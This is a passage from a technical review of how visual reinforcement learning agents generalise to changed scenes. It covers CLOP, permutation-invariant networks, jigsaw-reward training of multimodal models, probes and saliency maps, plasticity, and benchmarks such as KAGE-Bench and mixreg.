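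The comparison with plain PPO is more reliable because it shows the effect of adding a CLOP layer to the same agent. CLOP scored higher in 13 games, though the difference was negligible in two. It also raised the training score in several games (in *BigFish*, from 18.1 to 26.9), so its benefit was not limited to unseen levels. The probability $\alpha$ was 0.3 in 12 games and higher in *BigFish*, *Dodgeball*, *Chaser* and *Leaper*, which had four of the five largest relative gains. Part of CLOP's advantage may therefore come from tuning $\alpha$ for each game, though any value above zero seemed to help in the three games where the researchers varied it.

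The generalisation gap narrowed in 15 of the 16 games, but a narrower gap does not always mean a better test score. In *Plunder*, CLOP halved the gap from 2.8 to 1.4 only because the training score fell further than the test score, which dropped from 6.1 to 5.4. The same thing happened in *Ninja* and *CaveFlyer*. Bertoin and Rachelson conjecture that training with CLOP had not converged in these games. They also trained agents on harder versions of the games for 200 million steps, eight times as long, and CLOP still scored below plain PPO in *Ninja* (4.8 against 5.9) and *Plunder* (2.8 against 4.4). This counts against the conjecture, though harder games may also take longer to learn.

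Bertoin and Rachelson also tried two freer shuffles. One swapped cells across the whole grid, and the other shuffled each number in a cell's list independently, which mixes the features of different objects. In 10 of the 16 games, both lowered the test score, but they still usually beat plain PPO. This fits the idea that most cells contain background and can move anywhere without consequence.

None of these tests swapped a known cue, so they do not show which shortcuts CLOP weakens. CLOP should work best against a policy that has memorised exactly where things appear. But if a single cell already summarised the reading of Sonic's clock, CLOP would move that summary unchanged to a neighbouring cell, where the policy could still use it.

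### Agents that ignore the order of their inputs

CLOP trains an ordinary network to tolerate small displacements. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, instead designed a network whose structure makes the order of its inputs irrelevant. Their agent can keep working even if its inputs change order several times during an episode.

Ha and Tang (2021), in *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it works. They divide the observation into pieces, which are single numbers in some tasks and small image patches in others. Each piece goes to its own copy of the same small network, along with the agent's previous action. Every copy produces a message $v_i$, and an attention mechanism gives each message a weight $w_i$. In simplified form, the policy receives

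$$m = \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Changing the order of the pieces changes only the order in which the messages are added, so the sum stays the same.

In an ordinary network, the first input might always be the position of a cart and the second its speed, and the weights attached to each input reflect this. In Tang and Ha's design, a copy has no label for the number it receives, so it has to infer what the number means from how the number changes over time and responds to the agent's actions. A joint's speed, for example, may react to a push at once, while its position changes more gradually. The previous action also gives the copy indirect information about the other inputs, because the policy chose that action based on all the messages.

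Ha and Tang tested shuffling on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which receives 28 numbers describing the positions and speeds of its parts. They shuffled the numbers every 200 steps, and the robot adapted quickly and kept walking. It needed to adapt because each number goes to a separate copy of the same neural network, and each copy retains information from its old input after a shuffle and must infer what the new one means.

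In the pole swing-up task, Ha and Tang also added ten inputs of pure noise to the usual five and shuffled all fifteen. The agent still succeeded, so the noise must have had little influence on its actions.

To test missing inputs, they trained an agent to play *Pong* while it saw only 30% of the screen's patches, chosen at random and then fixed for the rest of the game. It played about as well as the built-in opponent. When they gave it more patches without further training, it played better, and with every patch in shuffled order it won all its games. An ordinary network could not accept the extra patches, because it takes a fixed number of inputs.

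It would be hard to make an ordinary network equally robust by training it on shuffled inputs, because Ant's 28 inputs have about $3 \times 10^{29}$ possible orders and training could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The architecture handles every order even before training. But it guarantees robustness only to the order of the inputs. A patch showing Sonic's clock would remain readable wherever it appeared, so the agent could still learn to rely on it.

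The architecture may nevertheless help with changes in appearance. Ha and Tang trained an agent to drive in a car-racing game with shuffled patches, then replaced the background. The agent could still drive without further training, and it had learned to attend to the edges of the road. They attribute this result to the difficulty of learning from unordered patches. The attention mechanism could also be the cause, since an agent that gives most of the weight to the road edges would be little affected by a new background, even if its patches were in order.

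### When position determines the action

In many tasks, an object's position determines what the agent should do. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be one or two cells ahead, and the agent should jump only when it is one cell ahead. If training swaps these two cells with probability $s$, an obstacle that appears one cell ahead is really there with probability $1-s$. At $s = 0.5$, the agent cannot tell from the apparent position whether to jump.

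CLOP avoids most of this damage because it rarely moves a feature far. An obstacle at the far side of the screen will seldom appear next to the agent, so the agent can still learn roughly when to act. Games probably vary in how much precision they require. CLOP's losses in *Ninja* and *Plunder* might come from blurring positions that matter in those games, although the experiments do not establish this. Heavy swapping does not always hurt, since the training score in *Leaper* rose from 7.1 to 9.9 with $\alpha = 0.8$.

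Ignoring order completely imposes a stricter limit. If $P$ rearranges the patches of an observation $o$, a permutation-invariant policy without memory must satisfy

$$\pi(a \mid Po) = \pi(a \mid o)$$

for every rearrangement. Imagine a ball in the middle of an otherwise blank patch, first near the top of the screen and then near the bottom. If everything else is the same, the two images contain the same patches, so the policy has to move its paddle the same way in both.

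An agent can overcome this limit only if it can infer position from other clues. For example, a patch might contain part of a border, or the agent might follow the ball from one patch to the next. Ha and Tang's agent had a perfect record in *Pong*, which implies that it could recover enough of this information. A game with identical patches and little motion would provide fewer clues.

### Rewarding a model for restoring the image

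CLOP aims at invariance, but three projects from 2025 trained models to recover the lost positions. They used multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A program cuts an image into pieces and shuffles them, and the model has to state the original order. Because the program did the shuffling, it can calculate the reward without human labels. All three projects used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with higher rewards than the others.

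*Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cut images into two, three or four strips, or into a 2-by-2 grid. One kind of question asked for the position of every piece, and the reward was the fraction of positions that were correct. Another asked how two of the pieces were originally placed relative to each other, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer in the required format earned a further 0.5.

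Before this training, the models did about as well as chance even on two-piece puzzles. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, solved 98.9% of them when answering without writing out its reasoning. The skill carried over only weakly to larger puzzles. On questions about two pieces, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 65.9% with three strips, but with four it was 53.9%, slightly lower than before training. On the 2-by-2 grid, accuracy was 14.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Wang and colleagues describe the models as generalising to more complex puzzles, which is generous given these results.

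In *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a 3-by-3 grid, which has 362,880 possible orders. A fully correct answer earned a reward of 1. A partly correct answer earned 0.2 times the fraction of pieces in the right place, so seven correct pieces out of nine earned about 0.16. An answer that used a piece twice earned nothing, which stopped the model from collecting partial reward by naming one piece for every position.

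Without the partial reward, the model failed to learn this puzzle. Almost every early answer is wrong, and if all the sampled answers earn zero, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Spatial-SSRL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only exact orders, but its puzzles had three or four pieces, so at most 24 orders were possible. The model also had a short period of supervised training first. Shuffled patches were one of five tasks, which also included finding a flipped patch and ranking regions by distance.

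### Gains on other visual tasks

The table shows average accuracy on other visual tasks before and after training. Each project used different benchmarks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The averages for Wu and colleagues come from their 13 individual results.

| Training | Model | Benchmarks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, relative position of two pieces | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
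| The same | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| The same | InternVL2.5-2B | 4 | 61.1 | 71.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, 3-by-3 grid | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, five tasks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 52.7 | 56.6 |
| The same | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7 | 45.9 | 50.5 |
| The same | Qwen3-VL-4B | 7 | 60.1 | 61.4 |

Training on two-piece questions barely improved the 7B model, although it had learned to answer them nearly perfectly. InternVL2.5-2B gained the most, but about 8 of the 10 points it gained came from one benchmark that involves counting toy vehicles, and its score on a test of spatial relations fell slightly. Better spatial vision doesn't obviously explain such a large gain in counting.

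Harder puzzles seem to produce larger gains. Wu and colleagues' model improved by 1.1 to 6.1 points on all 13 benchmarks, while a 2-by-2 version of the puzzle gave much smaller gains. They also trained a model to put six shuffled video clips in order, which raised its accuracy on questions about the direction of time by 5 to 6 points.

The average gain in *Spatial-SSRL* does not isolate the effect of shuffling, because the models trained on all five tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model on shuffled patches alone. Its accuracy rose from 35.1% to 42.8% on mazes and from 33.9% to 40.6% on judging the orientation of objects. Training only on flipped patches produced similar accuracy, 43.6% on mazes and 39.7% on orientation. The benefit may therefore come from practice at comparing image regions carefully, which tasks other than shuffling can also encourage.

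The training method also mattered. Wu and colleagues trained another copy of the model by showing it the correct orders instead of rewarding its own answers. This copy improved on most benchmarks, but its accuracy at locating described objects fell from 71.9% to 66.6%, while the rewarded model reached 74.5%. In *Jigsaw-R1*, the 3B model's average was almost unchanged at 69.5% after supervised training but reached 73.2% after reinforcement learning.

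### Shortcuts in the puzzles

A model can solve a jigsaw using superficial features, by matching colours along the edges of the pieces without recognising what the image shows. Liu and colleagues made some puzzles harder to solve this way by painting one piece white, so that the model had to place the others from the overall layout. Wu and colleagues cut 5% of the frames from each end of every video clip, because the last frame of one clip would otherwise closely resemble the first frame of the next.

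Even a model that uses the whole scene may learn that sky is usually at the top and road at the bottom. This helps with ordinary photographs, but it could mislead a robot whose camera has tipped over. The benchmark gains do not show whether a model relies on these patterns, because most benchmark photographs share them.

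## Measurements of what the agent's network encodes

An agent's score in a changed game shows how well it performs there, but not why. The network may have stopped encoding the background, or it may still encode it without the policy using it. The difference matters if the agent is trained further, because the policy can easily come to rely on a cue that is still in the representation. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to examine the network itself, and every method they use to do so can give misleading results.

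### Maps, plots, probes and edits

One way to make a saliency map is to cover a patch of the image and see how far the network's output moves. If $F(x)$ is the output for image $x$, and $x_{mn}$ is the same image with a patch covered at position $(m,n)$, the saliency there is

$$S_{mn} = \lVert F(x) - F(x_{mn})\rVert.$$

Covering part of an image can itself distract the agent. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, blurred patches of the image and found that some of their simulated robot arms mistook the blurred patch for the target, so the map highlighted places that had contained nothing important. Filling the patch from an average of many frames gave better maps, though these did not always agree with the numerical tests.

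Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommended using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by asking what the agent would do if the scene were different.

A second way to measure what the network encodes is to project its representations into two dimensions. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP turn each representation, often hundreds of numbers long, into a point on a plane, keeping close neighbours close where possible. If the points group by background, the background strongly affects the representation. Overlap between points from different backgrounds is weaker evidence that the network ignores the background because, as with high cycle-consistency, the network may still encode it, but less strongly than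 it encodes the moment of the game.

A *linear probe* tests for one chosen piece of information. The researcher freezes the network, records its representations $h_t$, and trains a linear model $p$ to predict a known quantity $x_t$ from them by minimising

$$\lVert p(h_t) - x_t\rVert^2.$$

*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses this method to measure how easily a linear model can recover a robot's physical state. Echchahed and Castro describe probes that predict the reward or an expert's next action, and whose accuracy correlates strongly with control performance. All of these probes test for information the agent needs. Testing for a shortcut would require a probe that predicts the clock or the background instead, and a good result would be accuracy no better than chance.

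A successful probe shows that the network encodes the information, but the policy may not use it. The network may also encode information in a form that a linear model cannot decode, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a feature by removing it from the network's computations and watching how the agent's behaviour changes. A small change doesn't prove that the agent could do without the information, because the network may have another way to get it.

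### Agents that encode each background separately

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside agents trained on random background colours. The task was CartPole, a pole-balancing game that the agents learned from images with DQN. A plain agent saw only a white background. A randomised agent saw a new colour in each episode, drawn from half of all possible colours. A third agent played only on white, but its training minimised

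$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(o) - f(\phi(o))\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\phi$ recolours the background of observation $o$, $f$ is the network's last hidden layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the feature-matching loss that Lee and colleagues added to random convolution. There the agent also played on filtered images, whereas here the penalty is the agent's only contact with other colours.

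Slaoui and colleagues then recorded a run on a white background, recoloured the images and passed every version through the networks. In a t-SNE plot, the randomised agent's representations for pink and green backgrounds formed separate groups, while the penalised agent's overlapped. The result was the same when the training colours were all either very dark or very light.

They also measured how much each agent's value estimates varied with the background colour. Averaged over ten runs, the standard deviation was 10.1 for the plain agent, 6.2 for the randomised one and 3.7 for the penalised one, so randomisation removed about two-fifths of the variation. The overlap in the penalised agent's plot is less informative, since its training minimised the distances that the plot displays. The separation in the randomised agent's plot is more surprising, because nothing in its training rewarded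 it for distinguishing pink from green. This separation fits the model of Song and colleagues, in which an agent can earn full reward by learning a separate code for each level.

If a network encodes the same situation in different ways, the agent can also behave differently. In a small grid world with two equally good paths, Slaoui and colleagues added a meaningless number, either 5 or −5, to the observation. Penalised agents always took the same path whichever number they saw, while randomised agents did so 86% of the time. The difference did not reduce reward here, but an agent that learns the same task separately for each number wastes some of its training.

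The penalty also improved transfer within the range of colours it covered. On CartPole, the penalised agent scored consistently well across that range, while the randomised agent's scores varied from colour to colour. In a car-racing game where part of the background could take any colour, the randomised agent failed to learn. The penalised agents learned to drive and coped with a wide range of backgrounds, and a larger $\lambda$ gave better results. But when Slaoui and colleagues tested CartPole agents on greys darker than any in training, both the randomised and the penalised agents did badly.

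To justify the penalty, they derived a limit on how much a change of appearance can cost. Let $K$ be the most that the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the image. For two appearances $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, the expected returns $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ satisfy

$$|\eta_1 - \eta_2| \le \frac{2 r_{\max} K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lVert \phi_1 - \phi_2\rVert_\infty,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The limit is very loose in long tasks, since $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. It also depends only on the policy's actions, so the theory gives a reason to want consistent behaviour and only an indirect reason to want a consistent representation.

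Dai and colleagues trained agents to control two kinds of simulated robot arm, with and without randomised visuals. Randomisation made the agents' representations more robust to visual changes, but its effects depended on the arm and on whether the agent also received readings from its joints. Agents without joint readings came to use fewer but more reliable visual cues. Agents could also overfit to the randomised scenes, and some failed in the simulator's much simpler default scene.

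### Training the saliency map

Some newer methods use saliency during training instead of only for inspection. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute how strongly each pixel affects the value estimate $Q$, keep the pixels with the strongest effect and black out the rest. If $\hat{o}$ is the result, training penalises

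$$\big(Q(\hat{o}, a) - Q(o,a)\big)^2$$

for the original image and again for its distorted copy. The value estimate must then depend almost entirely on the highlighted pixels.

This loss does not determine which pixels those should be. If $Q$ relied only on Sonic's clock, the map would highlight the clock, the blacked-out image would still contain it, and the penalty would be zero. The link to the task has to come from the other parts of the method, including predictions of the reward and the next representation, and ordinary value learning on clean and distorted images.

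Sun and colleagues compared the highlighted pixels with the pixels that matter to the task, using simulated control tasks with distracting videos. Both measures in the table are 1 for a perfect match. SVEA is Hansen and colleagues' method, and SGQN is an earlier saliency-guided method.

| Method | F1 score of the map | AUC of the map | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.462 | 0.833 | 467 |
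| SGQN | 0.463 | 0.862 | 747 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.566 | 0.908 | 853 |

The methods rank in the same order by AUC as by return. But SVEA and SGQN have almost identical F1 scores, although SGQN's return was 60% higher. Whether better maps seem to go with higher returns therefore depends on the measure.

The tests of separate components give more evidence of whether distortion changes the representation or the behaviour. With the value losses alone, the average return was 733. It rose to 819 when Sun and colleagues also penalised differences between the action probabilities for an image and for its distorted copy. This penalty updates only the policy's weights, not the encoder's, so most of the extra 86 points probably came from a change in how the policy used the representation. However, a better policy also collects different data, which can alter the encoder indirectly.

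### Measuring the background's share

Papers still commonly use projections as evidence. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* includes t-SNE plots where the task-relevant features gather into a cluster during training while the irrelevant ones scatter. It describes these plots as strong evidence that the method separates the task from the background. A tight cluster by itself is weak evidence, since a network that gave the same output for every input would also produce one.

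A better-controlled plot varies the task and the background independently. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) rendered ten movements of a simulated arm over each of ten background videos. The representations of DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing its observations, grouped by video, while those of the new method, VIBES, grouped by the positions of the arm and its goal. VIBES also grouped scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and goal about the centre, which leaves the correct actions unchanged. The paper also sets a numerical standard for ignoring the background. The backgrounds come from a pool of 88, so if a representation contained no information about them, the right one could be identified from it about 1.1% of the time.

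*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) measures how much the background influences latent action models, which infer actions from video. A linear probe recovered up to 79% of the pattern of background change from the actions inferred by one such model, LAPO. Swapping the background video changed the representation of another, LAOM, by up to 38%, compared with 3% to 6% for the paper's new method. Recolouring the agent itself changed the representation of a third model, MaskLAM, by 9% on average and by 20% on the cheetah task, but changed the new method's by only 1%. These models learn from video instead of reward, so the figures are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents, but they show how much of the background a representation can retain when nothing in training penalises it.

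### Do varied levels produce recognisable features?

Distortion adds variety to training. According to the *diversity hypothesis*, which a group of researchers proposed in 2020, variety may affect whether a person can recognise what a network has learned. For example, a network should develop recognisable features for objects if, and only if, it is trained on varied objects. The hypothesis applies separately at each level of description, from colours and edges to the layout of a whole scene.

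Researchers trained an agent for about 2 billion steps on *CoinRun*, a game that generated new levels throughout training. They used a method called attribution to calculate how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success. They grouped the results into a few directions in the layer's features, then looked at the game images that activated each direction most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

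They then tested these labels by editing the network. To remove a direction $v$, they multiplied the features by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which deletes the part of each feature vector that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by what the agent hit, over 10,000 levels.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
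|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Without the left-moving-enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Each edit mostly harmed the ability it was meant to harm, so the agent was using these features to avoid those dangers. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the 0.97.) The edited agent could still detect some buzzsaws, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting them. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit them in 32.2% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did.

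To test the hypothesis itself, they trained agents on several different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features they could interpret. The figures in the table are averages over the two agents, and those in the last column are averages over all four sets of judgements.

| Training levels | Success on unseen levels (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
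|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 |

Success and interpretability rise together over most of this range, but the judgements of interpretability were very noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. The group described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

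An agent trained on 100 levels also seemed to have learned a shortcut, much like relying on the clock in Sonic. Its estimate of success rose smoothly during a level, as if the agent had memorised how long each level lasted, and the features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects.

The extra levels changed the game's layout, which distortion doesn't do. The same group also tried retraining with newly generated pictures of the objects and with noise added to the image, to see whether they could then generate recognisable pictures of what each neuron responds to. Neither change made a noticeable difference. The hypothesis therefore has some support for varied levels but very little for distorted images.

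### Keeping the network able to learn

A rival explanation is that distortion helps an agent learn without making it ignore anything. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that distortion helps mainly by protecting the network's *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning from new data. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce plasticity because early value estimates are poor and the network repeatedly fits targets that soon change.

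The experiment compared DrQ-v2 agents trained on simulated control tasks under all four combinations of with or without the usual image distortion and with or without resets. Resets periodically give the network's last few layers new random weights but keep the stored experience. They are known to restore lost plasticity, so they should help only if the network has lost some.

Resets consistently improved learning when there was no distortion, but when combined with distortion they helped slightly or made learning worse. Distortion alone worked better than resets alone. Ma and colleagues conclude that distortion had already preserved the agent's ability to learn, so there was little for the resets to restore.

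They next asked which of the encoder, the actor and the *critic* (the network that estimates values) benefits most from distortion. For each part, they measured the share of units with a positive output, a common but imperfect sign of plasticity. Distortion kept this share high in the critic and made little difference in the encoder or the actor. The measure is less reliable in convolutional networks such as the encoder, which weakens the result for that part.

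They also replaced the encoder with one trained on ordinary photographs and froze it. Distortion still helped considerably, so the benefit didn't require improving the encoder. But the critic's layers also form a representation, and they still received varied features for each scene. The experiment doesn't show whether those layers stayed plastic or learned to ignore the variation.

A more specific test restored plasticity without changing the agent's current behaviour. Ma and colleagues froze the existing output layers $h_\theta$ and added two new copies that begin with the same random weights. For encoder output $z$, the new output is

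$$h_\theta(z) + h_{\theta_1'}(z) - h_{\theta_2'}(z).$$

The two copies cancel at first, so the output doesn't change. Training then adjusts only $\theta_1'$, which gives the agent fresh weights to learn with. Making this change to the critic considerably improved the later performance of an agent that had trained without distortion for its first million steps, but made no difference for one that had used distortion from the start.

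The timing of the distortion also mattered. Turning it off did no harm once the critic had recovered its plasticity, but an agent that had already lost too much plasticity could not recover when distortion was turned on late.

These results are good evidence about learning speed, but only for the distortion built into DrQ-v2, a random shift of a few pixels. Ma and colleagues did not test recolouring, masking or scrambling, and they measured scores only in the training environment.

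In one navigation test, the benefit of colour jitter partly faded with training. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object in a simulated house, then changed the appearance of the house without moving anything. When the surfaces, lighting, sky and objects all changed, agents trained with jitter for 150,000 steps did better than agents trained without it. After 300,000 steps, the success rates were 35% with jitter and 29% without, and the difference was no longer reliable. This looks more like faster learning than lasting invariance. But when only the goal object's appearance changed, success fell to 78% with jitter and 58% without, so jitter may still have reduced the agents' reliance on that object's exact appearance.

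### Separating the two explanations

Plasticity alone cannot easily explain the results with random convolution. In the robot-arm and *CoinRun* tests, agents trained without random convolution often mastered the training scene, so they had evidently kept enough plasticity to learn the task. Yet they did much worse in new scenes than agents trained with it. Faster learning and better transfer may therefore have different causes, and small shifts may mostly speed up learning.

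A direct test would use a game with a planted shortcut, such as a clock that indicates the right action throughout training. One group of agents would train normally, a second with resets, and a third with small image shifts that leave the clock readable. A fourth would train with a distortion that scrambles only the clock's digits. Training would continue until all four groups earned the same reward.

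The researchers would then show each agent the clock from a different moment of the game. If plasticity explains the benefit, agents trained with resets or small shifts should follow the false clock less often than plain agents, and about as rarely as agents trained on scrambled digits. If distortion works by making the cue unreliable, only the agents trained on scrambled digits should follow it much less often than plain agents. Switching the distortion off late in training would not show which explanation is right, because an agent that had stopped relying on the clock would have no errors to correct by returning to it.

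Finally, the researchers could train a probe to read the clock from each network's representation. If even a nonlinear probe failed on the agents trained with scrambled digits, the distortion probably removed the clock from their representations. If the probe succeeded, the researchers could delete the direction it found. If the agents then played exactly as before, they were probably encoding the clock without using it.

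## Tests of transfer to changed games and simulators

Benchmarks for comparing methods usually train an agent in one set of scenes and score it in another, rather than planting a cue and then falsifying it, as the clock experiment would. Ma and colleagues describe such a test as a choice of two sets of *contexts*, where a context is everything in the picture that the agent does not need for its decisions, such as the colour of the floor. The meaning of a score depends on how much the two sets differ and on whether anything besides the picture changes between them.

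| Test | Training | Testing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAGE-Bench | A platform game with chosen visual settings | The same game with one visual setting changed | Share of runs that finish the course, and return |
| Procgen | A fixed set of levels (often 200 or 500) | Unseen levels with new layouts and backgrounds | Points in the game |
| DeepMind Control generalisation tests | A simulated robot in one scene | The same robot with new colours or a video behind it | Return, up to 1,000 |
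| *CoinRun* with a moved coin | Levels with the coin at the right-hand end | Levels with the coin anywhere | Share of levels in which the agent gets the coin |

### One visual change at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a side-scrolling game whose visuals can be changed without changing its rules. It defines 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in each pair differ in one visual parameter, such as the background or the brightness, but have the same physics and reward.

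Let $\xi$ stand for the visual settings and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ for the probability that the game draws state $s$ as image $o$. A policy without memory then behaves in state $s$ according to

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s).$$

Cherepanov and colleagues proved that running the image-based policy under settings $\xi$ gives the same results as running $\pi_\xi$ directly on the game's states. Any true difference in score between two settings must therefore come from the agent acting differently in the same states. The same conclusion does not follow in Procgen, because a new level may be harder.

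They trained a plain PPO agent ten times for each pair. The table averages the results for each kind of change.

| What changes | Pairs | Success before the change | Success after it | Fall in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Moving distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Floor colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
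| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

Filters (brightness, contrast, hue, noise and similar changes) lowered the success rate the most, but background changes reduced the distance covered more than filters did. A run lasts 500 steps, and to succeed an agent must cover 490 of the roughly 500 units that a perfect run covers, so a few hesitations are enough to fail. Under the filters, agents still covered 88% of their usual distance.

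Success rates have to be read alongside returns. A program that ignores the picture and always presses right and jump succeeds in 59% of runs, more often than the trained agents did in five of the six rows of results after the change. But each jump subtracts 10 points, so the program's return is about −5,000, while the trained agents' average returns in the changed settings ranged from −280 to −936.

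In the background pairs, agents transferred better when their training backgrounds were more varied. Agents trained on black succeeded in 90% of runs on black but only 7% on purple. When agents were trained on red, green and blue, success fell only from 80% to 65% on purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds did as well with a new photograph (78%) as with the old ones (77%). Even with a single training photograph, success fell only from 94% to 85% on another one, perhaps because one photograph already contains many colours and textures, the kind of variety that recolouring is meant to add artificially.

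These figures are optimistic in that Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the best value each run reached at any checkpoint, separately for the original and changed settings. Someone using an agent in practice cannot choose a checkpoint by its score in a setting where it has not yet been tested. The researchers explain that they wanted to know whether good transfer was achievable at all, since it can peak at different times in different runs.

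As with *CoinRun*'s desert, failure on a new background does not show that the agent had used the old one as a cue. Some other pairs come closer to testing whether the agent relied on a cue. In one, success fell from 75% to 6% when seven moving shapes matched the agent in shape and colour, which suggests that the network had located the agent by its appearance alone.

### Coloured rectangles, crops and shifts

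Cherepanov and colleagues also tested several distortion methods on eight of the hardest pairs. One method, *cutout-colour*, covers a random rectangle with a random colour. The table shows the average return in the changed setting (higher is better).

| Change | Plain PPO | PPO with cutout-colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black background to noise | −1,979 | −304 |
| Black background to purple | −1,489 | −261 |
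| Seven shapes that look like the agent | −618 | −191 |
| Four added lights | −757 | −535 |
| Higher brightness | −632 | −323 |
| Hue rotated by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| Bright light in the centre | −1,071 | −577 |
| Cyan floor to red | −280 | −605 |

Cutout-colour did better in seven of the eight, but large gaps remained. Success with the look-alike shapes rose from 6% to 34%, but with the rotated hue it rose only from 1% to 3%. On the red floor, success fell from 32% to 4%. The coloured rectangles may have taught the agent to ignore blocks of an unexpected colour, which a red floor resembles.

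The improvement may not come from the rectangles alone, because the distortion methods ran on separate code, written with a different software library and connected to the game through an adapter. The cutout-colour agents also succeeded in every training run, while the plain agents averaged between 60% and 95%. Running the separate code without rectangles would show how much of the improvement came from the distortion. Choosing pairs on which plain PPO had done badly also tends to make any other method look better by comparison.

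Four other methods failed to learn the game, with training success of about 1%. They were PPO with random cropping and resizing, and three methods that learn from stored experience, DrQ, SVEA and CURL. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest they failed because the agent has to judge distances to cliffs and obstacles and time each jump precisely. Cropping and resizing change those distances on the screen and sometimes crop the agent out of the image. Random shifts move everything to a slightly different place at every step.

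The evidence that crops caused the failures is stronger than the evidence that shifts did. The agents trained with cutout-colour and with crops both used PPO, and only the one with crops failed. DrQ, SVEA and CURL learn differently from PPO, so their failure could have another cause. A shift also moves the agent and the cliff together, leaving the distance between them unchanged, so it should matter only if the network relies on where each object appears on the screen. Training PPO with small shifts and no other change would show whether shifts cause the failure.

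### Mixing pictures from different levels

In 2020, Wang, Kang and colleagues argued in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* that image distortions such as cutout, cropping and random convolution add too little variety. Each alters one image at a time without regard to the other training levels, so the result stays close to the original.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on unseen levels. Most of the experiments used six Procgen games with large generalisation gaps and three runs per method. Cutout-colour, cropping and random convolution all did worse than the team's own method, and in some games worse than plain PPO. The team suggests that these distortions made the training images differ from the test images in a new way without adding much useful variety.

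Their method, *mixreg*, blends observations $s_i$ and $s_j$ that usually come from different levels, and blends the training targets $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If $\lambda = 0.7$ and the two images have values of 10 and 0, the agent trains on a blend that is 70% the first image, with a target value of 7. Actions can't be blended this way, so the method uses the action from the image with the larger share. Blending the images but not the targets gave no improvement in some games, so the benefit seems to come partly from making the agent's estimates change smoothly from one situation to another.

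This adds variety, but it does not obviously weaken a shortcut. Suppose that the clock reading $v$ equals the obstacle distance $u$ in every training image. Then

$$\lambda u_i + (1-\lambda)u_j = \lambda v_i + (1-\lambda)v_j,$$

so the blended clock still agrees perfectly with the blended obstacle. Mixing should do more against an agent that has memorised a separate code for each level, because the blended images contain parts of two codes at once.

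Random convolution succeeded when only *CoinRun*'s background changed, but did poorly on Procgen, where a new level usually has a new layout too. Recolouring cannot prepare an agent for a new layout. CLOP and other methods later outperformed mixreg.

### Current scores on control tasks

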